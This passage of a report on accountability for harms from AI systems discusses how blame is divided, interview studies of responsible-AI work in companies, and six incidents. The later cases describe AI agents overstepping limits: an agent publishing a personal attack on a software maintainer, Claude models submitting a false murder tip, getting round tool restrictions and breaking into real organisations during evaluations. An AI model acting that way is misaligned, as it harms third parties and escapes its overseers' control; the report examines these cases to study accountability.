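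Someone can deliberately make an innocent colleague a cause of harm. An agent might issue a harmful command only when another agent has sent a routine message, so that the harm would not have happened without the message. Du and Chen staged similar attacks in 600 simulated incidents, and the innocent agent became a full cause in all of them. Their system never found that agent culpable, because the agent had breached no duty.

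This protection depends on how good the list of duties is. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. If the lender never required anyone to test its model on people with employment gaps, a system like theirs could find that nobody had breached a duty. The calculation would be correct, but the applicants would reasonably object that the lender should have required the test.

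### Is there a fixed amount of blame?

Dividing blame into shares assumes that there is a fixed amount to divide. *Responsibility and the 'Pie Fallacy'* (2021) rejects this assumption, arguing that how responsible someone is depends on that person, the outcome and the relation between them, not on how responsible anyone else is. Kiener's view that many people can each be fully answerable for the same harm supports this argument, as does the engineer's case. Her Shapley share falls when the calculation includes the chief executive, even though she skipped the same test with the same result. If the deadline is a good excuse, that is because it put pressure on her, not because the chief executive has taken some of the blame.

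Degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, but the objection still partly applies, because each signatory's degree falls as others sign. It is safer to read the degree as a measure of how much backup the organisation had. A degree of 1 identifies a person whose single mistake could cause the harm, which is useful to know in advance.

Blame for some harms may not be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared such harms to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination, with no ingredient accounting for a particular part of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar possibility among AI agents, "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions interact to produce a harm and no step is decisive. Better records would not help in such a case, and the harm is attributable only to the agents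 together. A Shapley calculation would still produce a number for each agent, but treating that number as a finding of fault would be a mistake.

Compensation differs from blame because a loss of €100,000 is a fixed sum. When each firm is liable for the whole loss, the victim does not have to wait for the firms to agree on a causal model, and if one firm is bankrupt, the others bear its share. Friedenberg and Halpern report that two legal economists, Ferey and Dehez, applied the Shapley value to cases in which each wrongdoer's damage depended on what earlier wrongdoers had done, and found that its results matched some past court decisions. A developer and its data supplier could reasonably use the Shapley value to divide compensation that one of them has already paid.

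## What do studies inside AI companies find about who answers?

Du and Chen calculated blame using a list of who had which duty, and changing the list changed most of the verdicts. Many real companies have no written list of this kind. Most of what researchers know about who answers for AI comes from asking the staff.

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computing and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on research with people who work in the industry. Two of the studies date from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

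Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies with an average of 27 people each, while 28 studies used surveys. Researchers observed people at work in only three studies and ran controlled experiments in only two. Only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another, so the true share is unclear. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft makes some of the software whose growing use they describe. Their account of progress therefore calls for some caution, although their findings about large companies are often unflattering.

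Interviews are good for learning how failures happen. An engineer might explain that he never thinks about misuse because nobody has given him time for it, which an interviewer would not learn from his employer's published principles. But the interviewer cannot learn from him how common this is or whether it has harmed anyone. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers mention companies putting responsible AI behind other development work. This is a count of papers, not companies, and many of the researchers had set out to ask about obstacles.

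The evidence is also thinnest for the newest systems. Most of the studies concern models that predict or classify, like the lender's, and few concern generative AI. Deng and colleagues name companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as places researchers still need to study. Outsiders can read and score the safety frameworks these companies publish, but the frameworks are a poor guide to what happens when staff meet to discuss a launch date.

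### From volunteers to job titles

In the early studies, responsible AI was mostly the work of volunteers. Developers found biases by accident or tested for them after a chat with a colleague. Deng and colleagues report that this has changed since about 2023. Companies now employ engineers, designers, policy analysts and ethics specialists to work on responsible AI, many have regular procedures for testing fairness, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of a change in attitudes than comparing different groups, though it still relies on what they remember and perceive.

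*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes the first of these jobs. It draws on interviews with 17 "ethics owners" at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Most had some responsibility for ethics in their job, and the rest had made it a personal mission. In corporate speech, the owner of a project sees that it gets done across the organisation but usually does not bear sole responsibility for it. One ethics owner gave talks, ran workshops, checked products and turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a guide for screening out clients. She could do all this well without having to answer for any particular release. A risk owner has a more demanding job, because they are the named person who answers for a particular risk.

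The ethics owners also found it hard to say where in the company they belonged, since their work overlapped with that of the legal, policy, safety and research departments. It was often unclear whether they should report to an inward-looking executive, such as the chief technical officer, or a more outward-facing one, such as the chief executive, the chief lawyer or the vice-president for product. The choice matters because an employee usually answers first to her manager, so an ethics owner who reports to the vice-president for product has to justify a delay to the person who most wants the launch.

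Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's older commitments might absorb its new commitment to ethics. The older commitments they named were meritocracy, technological solutionism (the belief that technology can fix any problem) and market fundamentalism. Microsoft Research lists the paper among its own publications, so this criticism came partly from inside the industry.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed practitioners at major companies about what helped or hindered them, what they would like instead, and how their companies might achieve it. The researchers worked at the consultancy Accenture, at Spotify and at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, quotes their comparison of responsible AI with legal compliance, privacy and diversity. In each field, organisations first published principles,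 then created jobs, and then faced the question of whether any of it had more than a cosmetic effect. Ruster also cites a study of ethics programmes at America's 1,000 largest companies in 1994, which found that most had adopted low-cost measures such as codes of conduct but differed greatly in how far they put these measures into practice.

Responsible AI now seems to have reached the third stage. The jobs exist, but Deng and colleagues describe severely understaffed teams and specialists in insecure positions. It is often unclear who must write the documentation. In finance, recruitment and health care, where discrimination law already applies, companies have made fairness testing a formal requirement but have rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. The lender could easily have such a requirement and still employ nobody who would think to test the model on people with gaps in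 their employment.

### Harm as the next person's job

The best-known study of how engineers see their own responsibility is *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022). It draws on interviews with 27 people, all but one of them men, who build AI systems at companies ranging from small start-ups to multinationals, in universities and on open-source projects. Hardly any of them denied that AI can do harm, but they usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the supply chain.

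Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. This is a sensible way to write a large program, but it causes problems when engineers treat the people whom the program affects as one more part that they need not know about. A man who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines, and asked how he could prevent a shooting if a buyer made the pipe into a gun barrel. An engineer who had built a demonstration of machine translation expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought that final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use. Even at a firm that dealt with its customers, which made virtual-reality software for the defence industry, the technical lead was glad that programme managers handled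 them, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

The pipe-machine argument has some force, since a person who writes a general tool cannot foresee all its uses. It is much weaker for the translation engineer, who knew what his system was for and could have tested it. Engineers who see themselves as one link in a chain can hardly deny contributing to a harm, but to be answerable in Kiener's sense, they must also have been obliged to guard against it. The engineers doubted that they were, and their employers had often given them no reason to think otherwise. One said that nobody "from the top" had told him to worry about responsible AI.

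The division of work also separated people from the knowledge they needed. A researcher who regularly talked to customers did not fill in his company's ethics assessment, because that was a job for software engineers, who might never have met a customer. A student building software to detect cancer in X-ray images did not know how the X-ray machine produced them, so he could not judge the limits of his data. The lender had the same problem, since its data team knew how employment gaps were coded but the head of lending saw only a score.

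Nafus works at Intel Labs. Because she and Widder did not name the companies in their study, readers cannot tell whether Intel was one of them.

Legislators have since assigned some of these responsibilities. The EU's AI Act places the main responsibility for a system on its provider, the company that builds or modifies it and puts it on the market, but this does not settle which department within the company is responsible. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK in fields such as cyber security, data analysis, product design and marketing. Ten complained that departments did not communicate, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some said that departments thought another department should handle their compliance and regarded the paperwork as a distraction from their real work.

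The same study found that staff in non-technical jobs tended to think accountability belonged to suppliers or the compliance department. Ten of the 15 described having to take other firms' compliance on trust, and said they could visit a supplier and still not know how it is really run. The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks, so these figures can't be used to estimate the proportion across the industry. Even so, people in quite different jobs from Widder and Nafus's engineers, interviewed some years later, also assigned the responsibility to others.

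### Duty without authority

A different difficulty is that staff whose job is to raise ethical problems can seldom do much about them. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The ethics staff's coworkers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But senior managers had given the ethics staff little authority and few resources, so the staff had to persuade each product team separately.

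Ethics staff faced three main obstacles. Companies organised their work around launching products, and might ignore a recommendation that would delay a launch. Managers judged success by numbers, and the benefits of ethics work are difficult to measure. Companies also reorganised their teams so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts they relied on. These reorganisations probably also damage accountability, because a manager who promised to fix a problem may have moved to another team by the time anyone asks about it.

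Ethics staff therefore took a personal risk whenever they pressed an objection, and Ali and colleagues found that the risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. If the company listens to an objector who is right, she has little to show for it because no harm occurs, but if it does not listen, she has annoyed the people who decide on her promotion. One engineer interviewed by Widder and Nafus mentioned Google's treatment of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru as a sign that companies care about ethics only until it affects their business.

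The sample may have been unusual. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed knew in advance that the subject was organisational barriers. Those who did not take part could have had worse stories or none. One of the four authors works at Google Research, and the companies are again anonymous.

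Ethics staff and engineers both told researchers that the real decisions lay with product managers, who set a product's priorities and coordinate the people working on it. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them in the technology industry, about their work with generative AI, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. The product managers mostly saw themselves as guardrails who keep their teams within standards that senior managers had set, rather than as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is acceptable. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with the matter. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

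Engineers look to product managers, who look to their own superiors, and Smith and colleagues ask where the chain ends. Researchers have rarely asked executives, whom Deng and colleagues list among the groups that need more study. A few employees have described executives' decisions. One engineer in Widder and Nafus's study learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. A senior data analyst told McCormack and colleagues that analysts show senior leaders several versions of a model, with different trade-offs between bias and profit, and that the leaders choose mainly by their financial targets.

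The analyst's story is discouraging about fairness but less so about accountability, because identifiable people at that company made the decision and could see what they were choosing. If somebody kept a record of the options, a regulator would know whom to call and what to ask. A regulator would find this much harder at a company where people at each level believed that the level above or another team had approved the model.

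The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that many people accept some responsibility without knowing what it requires. About 77 per cent said that they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Practitioners similarly told Nguyen and colleagues that they did not know the standards for their work. Only 17 per cent of Smith and colleagues' respondents said that the expectations, or the relevance of those expectations to their own role, were unclear. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because about 27 per cent said that they faced no challenges at all, so either at least 12 people gave contradictory answers or the table contains an error. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

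### Rewards for launching

Even a person with clear duties and enough authority may have good reasons not to act. One interviewee told Metcalf and colleagues that technology companies reward staff for revenue, launches and the time users spend on a site. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners the researchers attended, somebody raised the problem of including a measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. Several years later, a product manager told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on shipping products, and that stopping people from shipping without telling them how to proceed would be "a disaster for the company".

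A badly chosen target can weaken accountability. Some of the professionals interviewed by McCormack and colleagues received bonuses that depended on their systems obtaining a compliance certificate. This gave them a financial reason to get even a poor system through the assessment, and some thought the process left room for doing the minimum or even lying. If the lender's risk analyst earned a bonus for every model she approved on time, a regulator would learn very little from her signature.

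Smith and colleagues also tried to measure which conditions go with responsible behaviour. About 80 per cent of their respondents had adopted at least one of eight practices. The most common was protecting private data, at 47 per cent. Only 25 per cent had audited their generative AI tools, and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. People who reported committed leaders, published principles or a company policy on generative AI were more likely to report every one of the practices. People who reported clear incentives were more likely to report six of them. The exceptions were protecting data and being open about how a system works, which take a product manager little effort and don't need anyone's permission.

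The most dramatic result is an odds ratio of 14.44 for adversarial testing among people with a policy on generative AI, compared with people without one. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so it is inaccurate to say that a policy made testing "up to fourteen times more likely". If 5 per cent of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.44 would mean that about 43 per cent of people with one did, which is roughly nine times the share.

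The survey also does not show that writing a policy leads people to test. A company that already tests its systems may write a policy describing what it does, or a cautious chief executive may insist on both. Each respondent reported both the conditions and the practices, so an employee with a good opinion of her company may have overrated both. Google funded the study, and a large technology company in California helped to recruit the interviewees, on the understanding that it would not see the data.

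Senior managers sometimes change their minds. According to Deng and colleagues, staff argue that responsible AI can be done with less work, that it protects profits and reputation in the long run, that customers are asking for it, or that the law requires it or soon will. The legal argument works especially well in companies that already have a strong compliance department, and it can work before a law is in force. But practitioners in many of the studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, and some researchers warn that arguments from profit lead companies to do only what looks good. Start-ups find it hardest to make time for this work.

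### When colleagues do not volunteer

A company with a capable governance team can still depend on other staff choosing to cooperate. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates and training materials and coached colleagues through them, but the data scientists largely ignored these efforts. Responsible AI came up once in the project meetings, in passing. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that there were none. Another team filled in the assessment forms after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

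The study covered only one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings. But they saw what people did, which an interviewer does not, and the people they watched were not enthusiasts who had volunteered to discuss ethics. Studies that recruit volunteers may therefore give too favourable a picture of the ordinary employee.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to interest such people with stories about harms that their own systems might cause. In one example, software for scheduling repairs learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, so it keeps postponing maintenance until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read surprising and specific stories like this spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found more kinds of harm. The test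 could not show whether they later changed anything at work. The stories may also have given them a reason to look for problems without making anyone responsible for fixing them.

In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tried to make governance part of the developers' own work. Jarvers was the AI governance officer of a start-up with about ten people in development and related jobs. In November 2025, he and an outside facilitator spent 90 minutes with eight of them, turning 14 AI Act requirements into practical tasks. The company's products did not count as high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones did.

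The developers already did, or wanted to do, some of what the Act requires. For example, it requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and the engineers had been planning a logging tool to trace errors that customers reported. They were much less keen on technical documentation and formal risk management, which they categorised as "Money Pit", meaning high effort and low impact. In general, they valued rules that helped users or themselves and saw little point in rules that mainly helped auditors and regulators.

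This preference is understandable, but it is a problem for accountability, because a forum depends on records that are of little use to the people who have to write them. A note explaining why the data team coded employment gaps as it did would help the refused applicant but not the data team, which already knew why.

The workshop changed how some participants talked about regulation. One said that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". The tasks went into the company's ordinary project software, and the chief technology officer agreed to a plan for the next 12 months. Seven of the eight participants still agreed afterwards that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The study was small and had no comparison group, and its author was studying his own project, so the results show that such a workshop can work but don't establish that it usually will.

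Final responsibility for compliance also stayed with Jarvers. One person can reasonably answer for a task that many people share, and outsiders then know whom to ask. But this is fair only if that person can get the work done. Jarvers had to fit the workshop into a strategy meeting that the company had already planned, and the company's leaders were willing to spend at most 90 minutes on it.

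## Who has answered when AI systems did harm?

The people researchers interviewed inside AI companies mostly talked about harms that might happen. Once somebody has died or lost money, a forum has to decide whom to question and whom to punish, and it often leaves a public record. Six well-known cases make it possible to compare who gave an account, to whom, what was learned about the organisation, and who bore the consequences.

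### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the video while looking at work messages.

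The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several engineering decisions that contributed to the crash. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. The engineers had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to stop the car from braking at false alarms, and Volvo's own emergency braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Uber later told the investigators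 that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Managers' decisions had mattered just as much. Fortune reported that the unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the unit had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Five days before Herzberg's death, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed Uber executives a warning that the test cars were often in accidents and that some drivers lacked proper training, according to a 2018 report in The Information, a technology news site.

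The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed three contributing causes at Uber: poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also mentioned that Arizona had overseen the tests insufficiently and that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk.

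Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its report, a county prosecutor announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

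The NTSB learned the most about Uber but could not punish it. It can demand documents and interview witnesses, but it does not decide who is liable, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. It can only recommend changes, and it proposed that the road-safety regulator require a safety self-assessment from any company that wants to test self-driving cars on public roads. The prosecutor could have charged the company, but she decided against it before she could have read the findings on its safety culture.

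### Moral crumple zones

Many people regard Vasquez as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can instead protect a technological system, and the organisation behind it, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

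One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because a light in the control room responded to the command to close, not to the valve's actual position. Many early accounts nevertheless stressed the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly manually at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. Elish argues that automation takes over routine work, which lets people's skills decline, and then returns control to them at the worst moment.

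Vasquez does not fit this description perfectly. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators, whereas she could probably have stopped the car if she had been watching the road, which was her job. The metaphor does not mean that she was innocent.

The safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash arguably bore too large a share of the blame. People are known to be bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had removed the second person who might have kept her alert. If many other ordinary employees would eventually have looked away too, the people who designed the job share the fault. They faced no criminal consequences, and there is little sign in the record that anyone seriously considered which of them should.

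### Robodebt's ministers and officials

An inquiry can also examine the conduct of an organisation's leaders. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme used only arithmetic, not machine learning, and its calculations were wrong for anyone whose income varied.

The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. The averaging assigned her A$1,000 in each of them, so it looked as if she had hidden A$13,000. She had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years before. Previously, staff had usually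 checked such discrepancies with the employer before the government claimed a debt.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way would not be lawful unless parliament changed the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that the averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and it kept using the averages. Losing these cases did not threaten the scheme, since each ruling cancelled only one person's debt and the tribunal did not publish them. Similarly, if the refused loan applicant won an individual complaint, the lender could pay her and leave the model as it was.

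The Australian government conceded in the Federal Court in November 2019 that a debt based on averages was unlawful, and stopped relying on them. In 2021, a judge approving a settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Finding out who was responsible took a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel ministers and officials to testify. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led it. Her *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel". She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation, a finding he rejected. She also found that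 Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal to the cabinet was misleading and stayed silent. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people to other bodies for possible action.

Those bodies moved slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. It named only Campbell and Renée Leon, who had succeeded her as head of the department. Some of those still employed received penalties such as reprimands and fines, but the two former heads had left the public service and could not be penalised this way. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it. An inspector then criticised its chief for staying involved in that decision although he knew one of them,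 and in February 2025 the commission agreed to investigate all six. By then, more than five years after the government stopped relying on averages, no official had faced criminal charges over the scheme.

Robodebt shows that a forum with enough time and power can make considerable progress on the problem of many hands. Hundreds of people worked on the scheme, but Holmes was able to establish who had received the legal advice and who had decided what to tell the cabinet. Thompson's complaint that people give up the search too early seems justified in this case. The weakness was that judgement came several years after the decisions, which gave senior officials time to leave their posts.

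### Blaming the chatbot or the employee

Air Canada tried a different defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy, explained on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

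Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. (The argument would have been weak even if a human had answered Moffatt, because of vicarious liability.) Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

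Moffatt got his money without anyone having to identify the responsible employee, which is the great advantage of what Bovens calls the corporate strategy. But he got very little explanation. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not need to know who had tested it or how many other customers it had misled. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is good evidence that blaming the chatbot is an unpromising defence. We can learn little from it about how the airline managed its software.

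Elon Musk's company xAI blamed its staff. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction for its chatbot Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. In May, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had bypassed the company's review process and made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions.

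Both explanations may be true. If they are, one person could twice in three months change what a public product told millions of people, and a company that allows this has a problem with its controls. An employee in that position is not a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense, because the term describes operators who have too little control, while this employee had too much. Both the person who made the change and whoever left the system open to it could deserve blame.

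xAI did respond in May with promises that outsiders could partly check. It began to publish Grok's instructions, and said that it would prevent staff from changing them without review and have a team monitor the answers around the clock. In July, Grok nevertheless posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. This time xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update to its code, which it said had been active for 16 hours. It did not claim that anyone had acted without permission.

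The main weakness of these statements is that xAI chose what to disclose. It did not name the employee in the May incident or publish its investigation, and no forum publicly questioned the people involved. In Bovens's terms, xAI provided information, and readers had to decide whether to believe it.

### An agent with no visible operator

In February 2026, an AI agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected the change, and the agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It was at first unclear who could have made a statement about the attack.

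According to Nguyen and colleagues, the agent had a blog and accounts on a code-sharing site and a social network, all under an identity that could pass for human. The person running it could not be identified for more than a week. The software's standard template encourages this kind of persona with the words "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone". The software's developers, the companies that supply its models, the add-on authors and the operator are all separate parties, and the licence disclaims liability.

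Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mainly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own account or the original discussion. This is limited evidence from the person attacked, but it suggests that an agent with a convincing persona can lead people to judge a dispute between the agent and its target when the operator is the one who should be explaining.

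The agent published an apology, but it had nothing to lose and could not explain why somebody had let it publish unchecked articles about people. According to Shambaugh, the operator eventually came forward, but anonymously, and described the agent as an experiment that had run with little supervision. This was a partial account, but Shambaugh could not take the operator to court without knowing their name, and nobody reported any penalty.

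Nguyen and colleagues treat the incident as evidence that some arrangements make accountability unachievable, but it seems to show only that accountability can be hard to obtain. Someone had set up the agent and could have prevented the attack. The difficulty was in finding that person, much as the refused applicant had difficulty finding the data team. The sites that hosted the accounts may have had records that a court could have demanded, but a lawsuit to obtain them would hardly have been worthwhile for a volunteer with a damaged reputation and no obvious financial loss.

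### A false tip to the police

In the last case, the organisation behind the agent was known from the start because it reported the incidents itself. On 9 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about occasions when its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. The models had exploited software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and got round restrictions on data and on their own tools.

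Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, posing as a possible witness. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. However, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It seems foreseeable that a model with such a task would eventually fill in a real form. The useful questions are therefore who approved the test on live websites and who was supposed to check what the model did there.

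The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. The model sent it on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and the company alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Their site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it, but they said this did not make it any less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with information about a murder.

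Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. It briefed the White House, notified each government agency concerned, and turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These steps are reasonable, and withholding the names protects the victims, but it also means the public has to rely on Anthropic's own judgement of how serious the unnamed cases were.

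The company had already reported more serious incidents that summer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that models taking part in hacking exercises had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, they did. Neither firm had noticed, and neither had two of the victims. (Anthropic had not yet reached the third.)

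Anthropic wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, though the failure could easily have become a "nobody's fault" dispute with its supplier. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers look for the causes of a failure without punishing the people who made mistakes, so that those people will speak openly. This suits what Bovens calls the learning purpose of accountability, and Kiener would probably approve of the company's willingness to answer for a shared failure. But the published account does not state whose job it was to check the connection, so an outsider cannot tell whether someone was careless or nobody had been given the job.

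Outside scrutiny improved Anthropic's account of the incidents. The company first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, realised the search had missed some records and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

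Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company for its internal rules on when staff must report an incident to senior managers, to the people affected and to the government. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not said whether it would commit to safeguards that guaranteed the incident would not happen again. No company could honestly guarantee that. His question about reporting rules was better, as the police department's complaint later showed, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

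### What recurs, and what six cases cannot show

| Case | Who gave an account, and to whom | Independent finding about the organisation | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Uber and Vasquez to the NTSB; Vasquez to a criminal court | Inadequate safety culture | Probation for Vasquez; a private settlement by Uber |
| Robodebt | Ministers and officials to a royal commission | Senior people withheld or ignored legal advice | Compensation from public funds; findings of misconduct, with penalties for some officials |
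| Air Canada | The airline to a tribunal | Lack of reasonable care | About C$812 |
| Grok | xAI to the public | None | Promised changes to its controls |
| OpenClaw agent | An anonymous operator to Shambaugh and the public | None | None reported |
| False police tip | Anthropic to the police, the White House and the public | None | Public criticism; suspended internet access in evaluations |

The clearest pattern is that different bodies held the power to investigate and the power to punish. The NTSB and the royal commission learned a great deal but had to leave any punishment to others, who acted years later or not at all. The tribunal could order Air Canada to pay but had no reason to investigate how the company worked. In such cases, only a forum with both powers, or two forums working closely together, would meet Bovens's full definition.

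Organisations also tended to pay or repair the harm, while the people who ran them avoided the consequences. The only person convicted of a crime held the most junior position of anyone in these cases. This supports Elish, but it is one conviction, and the public findings on Robodebt are evidence against the pattern because they named a former prime minister and two heads of a department. How senior the blamed people are seems to depend heavily on how far up the organisation the forum is able and willing to investigate.

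No independent body had published a finding about the organisation in any of the three most recent cases. This is at least partly because investigations take time. The NTSB needed 20 months, and Robodebt's victims waited much longer. The kind of harm also matters, because a death obliges several public bodies to investigate, while an offensive chatbot or a tip in a spam folder may oblige none. The lack of findings therefore does not necessarily mean that AI developers escape scrutiny more easily than airlines or governments.

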